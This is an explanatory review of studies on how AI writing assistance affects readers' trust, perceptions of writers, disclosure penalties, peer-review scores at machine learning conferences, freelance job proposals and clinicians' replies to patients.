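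People applying for a job or answering a complaint would probably catch more of the plain mistakes, such as a wrong date. It is less clear that having something at stake would protect them from suggestions that change which points they make. Participants in the biased autocomplete experiments did not notice the influence even when the researchers had warned them about it, which limits how much being careful can help. But people with a strong interest in a subject often know more about it and have settled views, and the interviewees with firm opinions or professional training were among those who resisted.

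People with more at stake don't always take more time. An office worker with sixty unanswered messages may read a draft less closely than an experiment participant with nine. Participants in the email experiment commented that they would sometimes want the quick option and sometimes the more careful one, but a laboratory task covers only one occasion.

Each experiment also covers a single session with an unfamiliar tool. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn to recognise its tendencies or stop noticing them, and either could change the results a great deal. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, all well behind current ones. Newer assistants can often draw on a user's past messages, which would supply some of the information missing from the briefings.

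Zindulka and colleagues knew when a reply was wrong because their briefings set out beforehand what it should say. Such briefings have no equivalent outside an experiment. When Dana answers Sam, the only record of what she intended is her own memory, which the draft on her screen may already have changed.

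## Experiments with readers

Sam sees only the finished email. He does not know that Dana first wrote "maybe Thursday", or that she kept a suggested sentence because it wasn't wrong. He judges her by the text and by whatever he knows or guesses about how she wrote it.

Researchers have studied such judgements with three designs. In some experiments, they label a text as AI-assisted, whether or not it was. In others, readers see no label but have some reason to suspect AI. In the rest, a model has altered the text and readers are not told. The results differ so much that a finding from one design is a poor guide to the others.

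### Airbnb hosts and suspicion

*How the Perception that Profile Text Was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which Americans read the profiles of Airbnb hosts and rated their trust in each host from 0 to 100. The hosts had written every profile themselves. In the first experiment, some of the 389 participants watched a short video of an invented AI system and read that it had written all the profiles. Their average trust rating was 66.64, the same as that of the other participants.

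In the second experiment, the researchers told new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts the rest. Participants rated each profile on a six-point scale, and their trust was about 2.5 points lower for each step towards "definitely AI-generated". This doesn't prove that suspicion of AI caused the distrust, since people who distrust a host may be more likely to rate the profile as AI-generated.

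The third experiment, with about 200 people, dealt with this problem. The researchers first had other people judge which profiles sounded most and least like AI. Participants who believed that hosts had written everything trusted the AI-sounding profiles slightly more than the others (71.1 versus 69.3). Among participants who thought the set was mixed, the AI-sounding profiles lost 3.1 points relative to the others. They lost 4.4 points if they carried a label, and 5.0 if participants had to guess the origin of each profile before rating it.

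Jakesch, French and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Their explanation is that readers use a profile's origin as a clue only when origins differ. One participant called AI profiles handy "but also a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. Sam's inbox now also has messages of mixed origin, so suspicion could hurt Dana. The experiments also suggest that the harm might shrink if nearly everyone used AI and readers knew it. But the researchers ran them before ChatGPT existed and had to explain to participants what such a system would do.

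### What a label costs

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on trust in people who admit to using AI. In its 13 experiments, participants consistently trusted people who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. The people they judged included supervisors, professors, analysts and artists. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the experiments had over 5,000 participants, and trust fell by 16% to 20%, depending on the setting.

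The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and different wordings did not remove it. According to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, calling AI "just a tool" did not help either. Participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate still imposed a penalty, though a smaller one. Many of the tasks were analysis or art, so the experiments show more about using AI at work in general than about using it to polish an email.

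In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) examined why disclosing AI use affects trust. People who hear that someone used AI tend to think that the person is not doing the job in the normal way, is less committed to it, and has produced work that reflects less of their own judgement. Schilke and Reimann argue that each of these doubts leads to the next, in that order. Because their experiment varied disclosure, it gives better evidence that disclosure raises all three doubts than that one doubt leads to another.

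Readers also mark down creative writing, though less. In the 16 experiments of Raj, Berg and Seamans's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, 27,491 participants rated stories and other pieces lower when they believed that an AI model had written them or helped to write them. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. In Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues' *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, raters could not tell AI text from human text without labels, but they favoured whatever was labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%.

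Some studies found no penalty, but the result may depend on what participants were judging. In an experiment by Rae, summarised in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a label did not change readers' trust in the quality of the text, but they thought the writer less qualified and less hard-working. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports that labels may make no difference to how far a message about public policy changes people's minds. Readers need to know what a person did to judge their diligence, but not to judge their argument.

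Other null results are harder to interpret because the studies are small or differ from the rest in several ways at once. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, a 2024 paper, found that AI did not change how people perceived text messages. It also describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which readers trusted an email less the more they believed AI had contributed to it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 40 people read news stories, and their trust fell when a detailed note explained the use of AI but not when the note was a single line. Both kinds of note made them check sources more often. A sample of 40 is too small to show that one-line notes don't reduce trust.

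*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) provides the most serious counter-evidence, because its 1,637 participants had real money at stake. They played a trust game in which player A decides how many points to send to player B, the researchers triple them, and B decides how many to return. Before A chose, B wrote a message asking for A's trust, with or without an AI tool that suggested the next words.

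In the first experiment, A sent similar amounts of money whether the message had a label saying that B had used AI, a label saying that B had not, or no label. The data were four times as likely if the labels had no effect on the amount sent as if they had one, which is fairly weak evidence, and 37 times as likely if they had no effect on how much A reported trusting B. In the second experiment, each A read eight messages. Messages that B had written alone earned slightly more points, but labelling made no difference. Because the tool saved time, B earned more trust per minute when using it.

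These players met once, and A knew that B was writing to get money. Readers probably see little sincerity in such a message to begin with, so a label can't reduce it much in their eyes. Purcell and colleagues limit their conclusion to one-off dealings like this.

### Altered posts with no label

In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, each of the 214 participants rated four unlabelled posts. One was original, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that runs on a home computer, had altered the other three. The four prompts asked the model to refine the post, to refine it and add a new idea, to fit it to LinkedIn, or to fit it to LinkedIn without sounding like AI.

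The researchers had predicted that readers would trust the altered posts more because they are more clearly written. The difference in trust was 0.016 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error from about −0.09 to 0.13, which rules out an average effect of more than about an eighth of a point. Transparency ratings hardly differed either.

Within that average, readers trusted Claude's versions 0.18 of a point more than Gemma's, and they rated posts from the plain LinkedIn prompt above those that a model had only refined. Of the eight combinations of model and prompt, only Claude with the prompt that added an idea beat the originals on both trust and transparency, and one success in eight could be chance. There is no sign that readers marked a post down for containing an idea its author never had, but they had no way to see where any of the ideas came from.

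Afterwards the participants saw the same posts again and judged whether a human had written each one without AI. They were right in 49.1% of 856 judgements, wrong in 37.7%, and answered "don't know" in the rest. Joos and colleagues call this close to chance. But readers called the altered posts AI 43% of the time and the originals 22% of the time, so they could partly tell them apart. They mostly failed because they assumed a human author when in doubt, which worked poorly because three-quarters of the posts were altered. The participants didn't know that.

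Telling the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to spot. Readers spotted 45% of the posts produced with that instruction, compared with 41% when the prompt asked only for a fit with LinkedIn and 39% when it said only "Refine this post".

Participants rated the altered posts lower if they said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI, and slightly higher if they said they had not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the near-zero average may combine two opposite reactions. It also fits the Airbnb result, in which AI-sounding text did well until readers began to wonder about it.

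### The cues readers rely on

People have clear ideas of what AI writing sounds like, but those ideas can be wrong. Participants in the Airbnb experiments largely agreed on which profiles seemed machine-made, though humans had written all of them. They cited lists of irrelevant facts as signs of AI, and took chatty wording and personal details as signs of a human.

For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman ran six experiments in which over 4,600 participants read self-descriptions for jobs, dating and home rentals, some written by people and some by AI. Participants could not reliably tell them apart. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though a model can produce all of these on request. AI text chosen for these features can seem "more human than human". *Generative AI and Perceptual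 Harms* (2024) adds wordiness and grammatical errors to the list of misleading clues.

The cues may be more useful for polished text than for text a model writes from scratch. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer when van Nuenen had models improve people's stories, so a text without them is a little more likely to have been through a chatbot. But many people write formally without help, and they will be suspected too. Van Nuenen could measure the change by comparing the stories with the writers' drafts, which readers don't have.

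### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared readers who knew how a message came about with readers who had to guess. They asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email, always generated by ChatGPT, was a thank-you from a close friend, a colleague's comments on a marketing project, or an application for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, diligence and intelligence, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single score. One unit on this score is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary.

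| What participants knew about the message | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it word by word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated all of it | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use was very large. But people who were told nothing about AI rated Alex just as they would a person known to have written every word. Reminding them that a chatbot might have done the writing lowered their opinion only a little.

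Zhu and Molnar used these scores to work out how likely the reminded readers thought it was that a chatbot had written the message. They assumed that an uncertain reader averages the two certain impressions, weighted by the probability *p* of AI:

0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

This gives *p* = 0.26/1.33, or a little under 20%. The figure was similar in all four scenarios, from 14% for the data analyst's application to 24% for the nanny's.

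The researchers consider this naive, because 46% of the same participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is not quite fair, since many people who use a chatbot once a fortnight write most of their messages without one, and participants reported using one on an average of only 2.25 days out of 14. A guess of 20% that an email was wholly generated by AI may have been about right in late 2024. The group that heard nothing about AI is better evidence of naivety, because its ratings showed no allowance for chatbot use.

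### Who the writer seems to be

Readers form an impression of a writer from the text, even if they never think about AI, and AI rewriting can change that impression. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political statements, such as one calling for compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a second version, working from the writer's full paragraph, from bullet points giving their reasons, or only from a number between 0 and 100 showing how strongly they agreed.

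Writers could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed anything in only 23% of cases. In 63% of cases they preferred the result to their own paragraph. Another 10,017 people, who were not told that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 characteristics. In the main comparison, the researchers left out the model's versions where the writer had clearly preferred their own paragraph.

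All 29 ratings shifted. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted versions 23 points more informative and about 9 points clearer. They rated the writers about 8 points more confident and 10 more optimistic, and also friendlier and less angry. They rated the writers' political views 4 or 5 points more extreme.

Readers also took writers for people of higher social standing when AI had helped them. The odds of seeming better educated rose by a factor of 5.3. For example, if readers took 30 in 100 writers for graduates from their own paragraphs, they would take about 69 in 100 for graduates after AI help. The odds of seeming to have a higher income rose by a factor of 4.4, and the odds of seeming to be a native English speaker by 4.1. Perceived ethnicity barely changed, as the odds of seeming White rose by a factor of only 1.1.

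Röttger and colleagues call these shifts distortions, but they compare them with how readers saw the same person's unaided paragraph, not with facts about the person. Readers may find it easier to recognise a careless typist as a graduate after a model has tidied the text. The change in apparent opinion is harder to defend in this way, because the writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, though they were glad to seem clearer.

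AI help made writers look more alike. Those whose own paragraphs made them seem unsure of themselves gained about 18 points in apparent confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Shifts were larger when the model helped more, averaging about 10 points when it started from a number or bullet points and 5 or 6 when it started from the writer's full paragraph.

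This helps to reconcile the study with the LinkedIn experiment. The posts that Joos and colleagues altered were finished and written for a professional network, so they needed little repair. A model had much more room to improve ordinary people's quick paragraphs on politics.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to prevent the shift towards more extreme views. Warning writers about it did not lead them to edit more or to like the AI text less, much as warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance had no reliable effect either. They succeeded by generating several versions and having a program trained on readers' ratings choose the one that would come across most like the writer's own paragraph.

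That method cut the shift from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also cut the share of writers who preferred the AI version from 59% to 49%, because the versions that seemed less extreme also seemed less confident and less clear. Companies that make writing assistants therefore have a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

Impressions like these affect what readers do. In a trust game, 802 people each had 20 pence a round and sent about 1.6 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In another experiment, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and small or absent where it had changed little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortion and not from AI assistance as such. But AI changed impressions most where the person's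 own writing was weak, so the effects may largely come from readers trusting a good paragraph more than a bad one.

In research presented at the CHIWORK 2025 Workshop on Generative AI Disclosure, Ownership, and Accountability, both people and language models rated articles lower when the author disclosed AI help. People's ratings did not depend on the author's apparent race or gender. The models favoured articles under the names of women or Black authors, but only when no AI help was disclosed.

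### When effort is part of the message

Part of an apology's value is that the sender has thought about the harm and found something to say. Zhu and Molnar explain this with signalling theory, which holds that a signal is more believable when it demands more of the sender. A handwritten apology is more convincing than a text message because it takes more time and is harder to fake. An apology that takes ten seconds to generate gives the reader much less evidence of remorse, even if the sender is sorry.

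Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate the apology or correct its grammar. Readers judged a fictional company similarly when it used ChatGPT to help write its apology for a data breach.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared personal writing with other kinds. They gave 261 people in Japan texts ranging from a thank-you letter to an encyclopedia entry and asked them to rate the author. Participants then read that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had written all the texts, with light human proofreading.

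The more of a text readers were told came from AI, the more its author's reputation suffered. Authors' perceived trustworthiness, warmth and likability fell most for personal messages, but their perceived competence fell more for factual writing. One reader, told that 10% of an apology came from AI, wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere". Another did not want a long AI letter to a friend in hospital, only "some words of encouragement in their own voice". Three-quarters of the comments about laziness or lack of effort came from people who had read that at least half of the text came from AI.

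Some participants were told that the author had used no AI, and several of them praised the author's sincerity and skill, although GPT-4o had generated the text. Their reaction shows how much the sincerity they perceived depended on what they believed about the sender. The design may exaggerate the effect, because asking people the same questions before and after telling them whether the author used AI invites them to change their answers.

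None of these experiments tested a condolence letter, but the hospital letter comes close, and a bereaved reader presumably has as much reason to care whether the sender made an effort. The percentage of a text written by AI is also a poor measure of effort. Someone writing in a second language might spend an hour with a chatbot working out how to say sorry, and a label reading "70% AI" would make them look lazy. Effort matters little in Dana's email about Thursday, and Sam may be happy that she didn't spend long on it.

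### Honest disclosure and silence

If Dana tells Sam that a chatbot helped with her email, she will probably lose some of his trust, but if she says nothing, he will probably assume that she wrote it herself. Saying nothing is also risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person admitted it.

Whether a writer does better to stay silent then depends on the chance of being caught. If exposure would lose Dana twice as much trust as an admission, and only trust matters, silence is the better choice as long as the chance of exposure is below one-half. Readers who have only the text seldom recognise AI help, so her chance of exposure is likely to be far lower, unless detection software proves more reliable than those readers. Writers who disclose anyway lose trust that the others keep, and their honesty makes the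 silent writers look as if they needed no help.

According to Schilke and Reimann's experiments, compulsory disclosure would spread the penalty more evenly but not remove it. The Airbnb results suggest that the penalty might fade if readers assumed that everyone uses AI. Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI reacted more mildly. According to the University of Arizona, it is unclear whether the penalty will shrink as AI becomes more common.

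Saying more specifically how AI was used might help. Glikson and Asscher's readers were more forgiving of grammar correction, and "I used AI to check my spelling" gives a reader far more information than "written with AI". But in the small news experiment, detailed notes about AI use lowered trust, while one-line notes did not. Perhaps detail reassures readers only when it describes a minor use of AI.

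### Strangers, friends and colleagues

Nearly all these participants were judging strangers from a single text. Sam has worked with Dana and may know that she is careful with figures, so a clumsy or polished email should change his opinion of her less than it would change a stranger's. But he also knows how she usually writes, and might notice at once if she started sending him neat paragraphs about her other commitments. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that repeated contact could weaken or strengthen the effects they found.

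Participants in Zhu and Molnar's scenarios were about as suspicious of a friend and a colleague as of the two job applicants. One participant, on learning that a close friend's thank-you message came from a chatbot, said they would be "very upset and hurt". But these friends were imagined and had no shared history with the participants. Participants also estimated that 34% of the people close to them had ever used a chatbot for messages, compared with 42% of Americans in general. So people may be less alert to AI in messages from those they know, though discovering it there would hurt most.

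*Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* comes closer to real relationships, surveying 406 people about their memories of someone else's use of AI. The more respondents thought the person used AI, the less they trusted that person, partly because the person seemed less warm and less competent. The survey cannot show whether the distrust or the belief about AI use came first, since people may readily assume that a colleague they already distrust uses a chatbot to write. To find out, researchers would have to follow pairs of people who write to each other regularly, starting before either of them uses an assistant.

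## Studies of AI-assisted writing in use

Few people in these experiments had much to lose if a text misrepresented them. Researchers have also studied writing with consequences, including peer reviews of conference papers, bids for freelance work, clinicians' replies to patients, and police reports. Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell who used AI and what they would have written without it.

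These settings also differ in what they record. A conference usually receives only the finished review. A freelancing website can log clicks on its own writing tool. Hospital software can store both the model's draft and the reply the clinician sent. California now requires police departments to keep the first draft of a report.

### Peer reviews at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish many of their papers at conferences, where other researchers score each submission and explain the score. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts its reviews online, even those of rejected papers, which makes them easy to study. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, sorted the reviews for the 2026 conference into five categories, from fully human-written to fully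 AI-generated.

Pangram's detector classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Pangram ran it on reviews from 2022. The detector mistook about one in 1,000 for lightly AI-edited and none for fully AI-generated, but these error rates come from Pangram, which sells the detector.

ICLR let reviewers use a model to improve grammar and clarity if they disclosed it, and treated generating a whole review as a potential breach of its code of ethics. Some reviews in the middle categories may therefore have been within the rules, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that the conference forbade AI-generated reviews.

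Emi also found that reviews containing more AI-generated text had higher scores. He argues that if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions, AI and human reviews would have the same average score, so reviewers must be delegating the judgement to AI too. The averages alone cannot establish this, because reviewers who use AI may be busier, less expert or more lenient than the rest, and they may have received different papers.

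Abdulhai and colleagues removed the last of these problems. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review, according to Pangram. Their abstract says that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in their results are 4.43 for the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 for the human ones, a gap of 0.3. ICLR scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so a gap of that size would appear if about one AI-generated review in seven scored the paper one step higher than the human review did and the rest gave the same score.

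Even small gaps in review scores can change acceptance decisions. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a different detector on reviews for the 2024 conference and found a gap of 0.14 points. They also paired papers on similar topics whose scores matched except for one review, which was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. The conference accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often, and 4.9 points more often when the other scores were near the borderline.

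Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at what the reviews praised and criticised. They had GPT-4o label each review with up to three strengths and three weaknesses from a fixed list. For some of these labels, the table shows the share of reviews that received each one, calculated from the paper's label counts.

| Point raised in the review | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
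| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Practical application, as a strength | 6% | 10% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |

The AI-generated reviews commented less on whether a paper was easy to follow and more on whether its method would work at a larger scale or on other problems. One plausible reason is that a badly organised paper wastes a human reader's time, so the reader complains. Another is that questions about scale and generalisation apply to almost any machine learning paper.

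*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides some support for the second explanation. Baumann, Pei and colleagues had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers and found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of about 22% of them. The most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. AI reviews of the same paper also resembled one another more than human reviews did, so an editor who receives three AI reviews may not have three independent opinions.

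The difference in similarity was much smaller among the real reviews. The average similarity score was 0.486 between AI-generated reviews of different papers and 0.467 between the other reviews. This may be because no human took part in the simulated reviews of the 60 papers, whereas a reviewer can steer a chatbot and still produce a review that a detector classes as fully AI-generated.

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted the conference's decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score ranks the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71%. This gap is weaker evidence of poor judgement by AI than it looks. Only a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, so a typical paper probably had more human scores than AI ones, and averaging more scores gives a steadier result. The senior researchers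 who recommend decisions also read the reviews. ICLR had asked them to look out for poor AI-generated ones, so they may have given those less weight.

The comparison by Abdulhai and colleagues has several limitations. A detector sorted the reviews by wording alone, so the group labeled fully AI-generated contains the reviews that look most like raw model output. The results are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who rewrote what the model gave them. GPT-4o then coded the reviews. Emi notes that AI-generated reviews often put a short bold label on each point, and a model may match such points to a list more easily than it matches a human reviewer's loose paragraph. The two reviews of the same paper also come from different people, and someone reviewing outside their field might be more likely both to use a chatbot and to avoid harsh criticism.

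The finished reviews also can't show what the reviewers thought. One reviewer might tell a chatbot to write up a lukewarm opinion with a score of 4, and get exactly that. Another might paste in the paper and accept whatever verdict came back. A detector could class both reviews as fully AI-generated, although only the first was written to express the reviewer's own opinion, and the second reviewer may not have formed one.

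### A trial of the rules

An experiment can remove the differences between reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two policies at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. One policy banned all use of language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

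Among the papers whose authors agreed to either policy, the organisers moved a random 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and senior researchers rated them very slightly better.

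Kim and colleagues also took some of the reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, randomly assigned each to one, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores differed by 0.002 points, and the permissive group again wrote slightly more. This time the quality ratings did not differ.

This does not refute the ICLR results, because the trial tested the policies, not the use of AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. In a sample of reviews by the randomised reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of those written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. So the ban reduced apparent AI use by only about 13 reviews in every 100.

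A rough calculation shows why this matters. The gap of 0.3 at ICLR is 0.15 of a step on its six-level scale, and ICML's scale also has six levels. If using AI raises a score by 0.15 of a step, and the permissive policy added AI to 13% of reviews, the expected difference between the groups is

0.15 × 0.13 ≈ 0.02 points

The comparison of 940 papers had a margin of error of about 0.07 points either way. Kim and colleagues argue that disobedience alone can't explain the null result, because the policies did change behaviour. Their argument holds for a large effect of AI on scores, but an effect as small as the one at ICLR would not have shown up. The trial shows that a conference that permits polishing should not expect its decisions to change much, at least while so many reviewers ignore a ban.

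Neither conference knew what its reviewers would have written alone, and ICLR's rules for 2027 are meant to change that. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses a model to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their exchanges with the model and an assessment they wrote without AI. The organisers will treat a substantial mismatch between the assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. If reviewers comply, researchers could compare each reviewer's own assessment with the final review. But if a reviewer asked a chatbot about the paper first, the assessment would no longer show what they would have written alone.

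### Applications for freelance work

A review matters for the judgement it contains, but employers read job applications partly to learn things about applicants that they can't simply take the applicants' word for. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how applicants can convey such things by putting in effort. The same theory underlies the finding that a quickly generated apology is less convincing.

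Suppose two programmers, one able and one not, each stand to gain $100 from a job. A proposal tailored to the job raises the chance of being hired from 5% to 15%, so it is worth $10 on average. The able programmer quickly sees what the job involves and spends $4 worth of time on the proposal. The weaker one would need $15 worth of time to do the same, so they send a stock letter. An employer can then tell the two apart, even though the tailored proposal doesn't prove that its writer can code.

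A chatbot reduces the cost of tailoring a proposal to 10 cents for both able and less able applicants, so both send tailored proposals. Previously, only able applicants did. If half of all applicants are able, an applicant who sends a tailored proposal now has a one in two chance of being able, which the employer knew before reading it. The employer starts to ignore tailoring and looks at something else, such as who asked for the least money.

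Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used about 61,000 postings for coding work between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. The texts were short, though people often describe the study as being about cover letters. Before ChatGPT, the average proposal was 89 words long, and workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the post and writing a reply. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business, in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a little information beyond the price is valuable to them.

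To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, such as whether it showed that the worker had read the post. They gave double weight to the five questions about the specific job. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same worker, they set its scores on those five questions to zero.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. From March 2024 on, it was worth about $15. The value of each point fell more steeply, from about $9 to $3, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. According to the paper's abstract, employers were willing to pay for tailoring before language models but not after. This overstates the result, since a higher-scoring proposal still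 had some value to employers.

Tailoring also stopped being a sign of effort. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, even among proposals by the same person. In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer were less tailored. Perhaps workers who sent the tool's text at once kept all its references to the job, while those who edited it removed some. After language models spread, a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully.

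The tool writes proposals from the job description and the worker's profile, both of which the employer can already see. By the data processing inequality, an employer can't learn anything more about the worker from an unedited proposal, except that the worker used the tool. The proposal may still be convenient because it puts the relevant parts of the profile in one paragraph.

### The estimated effect on hiring

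To estimate how losing this signal would affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a mathematical model of the market to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%.

Two features of the market produce this result. A worker's visible record, such as ratings and past jobs, explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability, so employers had little else to go on. Able workers tended to have slightly higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once employers hired more on price. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers.

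The 19% and 14% come from a simulation in which tailoring conveys nothing. Employers in 2024 still gave it some weight, so the loss of the signal had probably changed hiring by less than these figures by then. The simulation also leaves out language models' other effects on the market, such as the rise in average applications per job from 29 to 63 and any improvement in how well workers did the jobs themselves.

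*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern on Upwork, another freelancing site. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the skills listed in workers' profiles became less useful for predicting which workers clients wanted after ChatGPT appeared, and price became more useful. Clients may have stopped trusting the profiles, or they may have cared less about skill because they expected that any worker could do the job with AI. The second explanation would have nothing to do with how people write about themselves.

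The effect may be weaker in ordinary hiring. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. If employers could identify such letters, the letters would again help them judge applicants.

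AI writing tools do not always make applicants harder to tell apart. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* discusses research by the economist Bo Cowgill, who argues that the outcome depends on who benefits most from the tool. If weak applicants gain most, everyone's application looks alike, but if strong applicants do, the differences between applicants may become clearer. Freelancer.com's one-click tool needs almost no input from the user, so it is probably closer to the first case than a chatbot that works better with careful instructions.

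In all these studies, it is hard to tell who used AI. Cui, Dias and Ye point out that outside the laboratory, neither employers nor researchers can easily identify AI-assisted applications. Galdin and Silbert could tell when workers used the website's own tool, as they did for 14% of the later applications, but counted proposals pasted in from ChatGPT as unaided. Their comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT avoids this problem, but it also reflects every other change between the two periods.

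The data also don't show what the workers meant. A tailored proposal implies that the writer has read and understood the job post. Employers became less able to rely on that implication, but a worker who clicked the button may still have read the whole post and meant everything in the reply.

### Clinicians' replies to patients

Some hospitals' record systems use a language model to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Clinicians can edit the draft or write their own reply. Because the software can keep both the draft and the reply that was sent, researchers can compare them to find out how much of the model's text reached the patient, without needing an AI-text detector.

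Often very little of the AI's text ended up in the sent message. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties, working in Dutch, who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started 58% of the messages from the AI draft and the rest from a blank reply. Of the replies that began as drafts, 43% kept more than a tenth of the suggested text, which is 227 messages, or about a quarter of the total. That threshold is low, since a tenth of a 40-word draft is four words.

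In one of the study's examples, a patient who had recently had norovirus was about to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting that long. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy and agreed about the three weeks, but told the patient to wait four. It also explained what would happen if the result was high, and ended by wishing the patient well.

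*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies, in which American physicians had access to drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4. In the examples, physicians kept the pleasantries and edited the substance, although some complained that the drafts were too nice in tone or too quick to suggest an appointment.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* prints drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. One 103-word draft discussed a patient's knee pain, elbow pain and pending test results, and the physician's reply was 59 words. In another case, the physician sent the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added a second with details about the patient.

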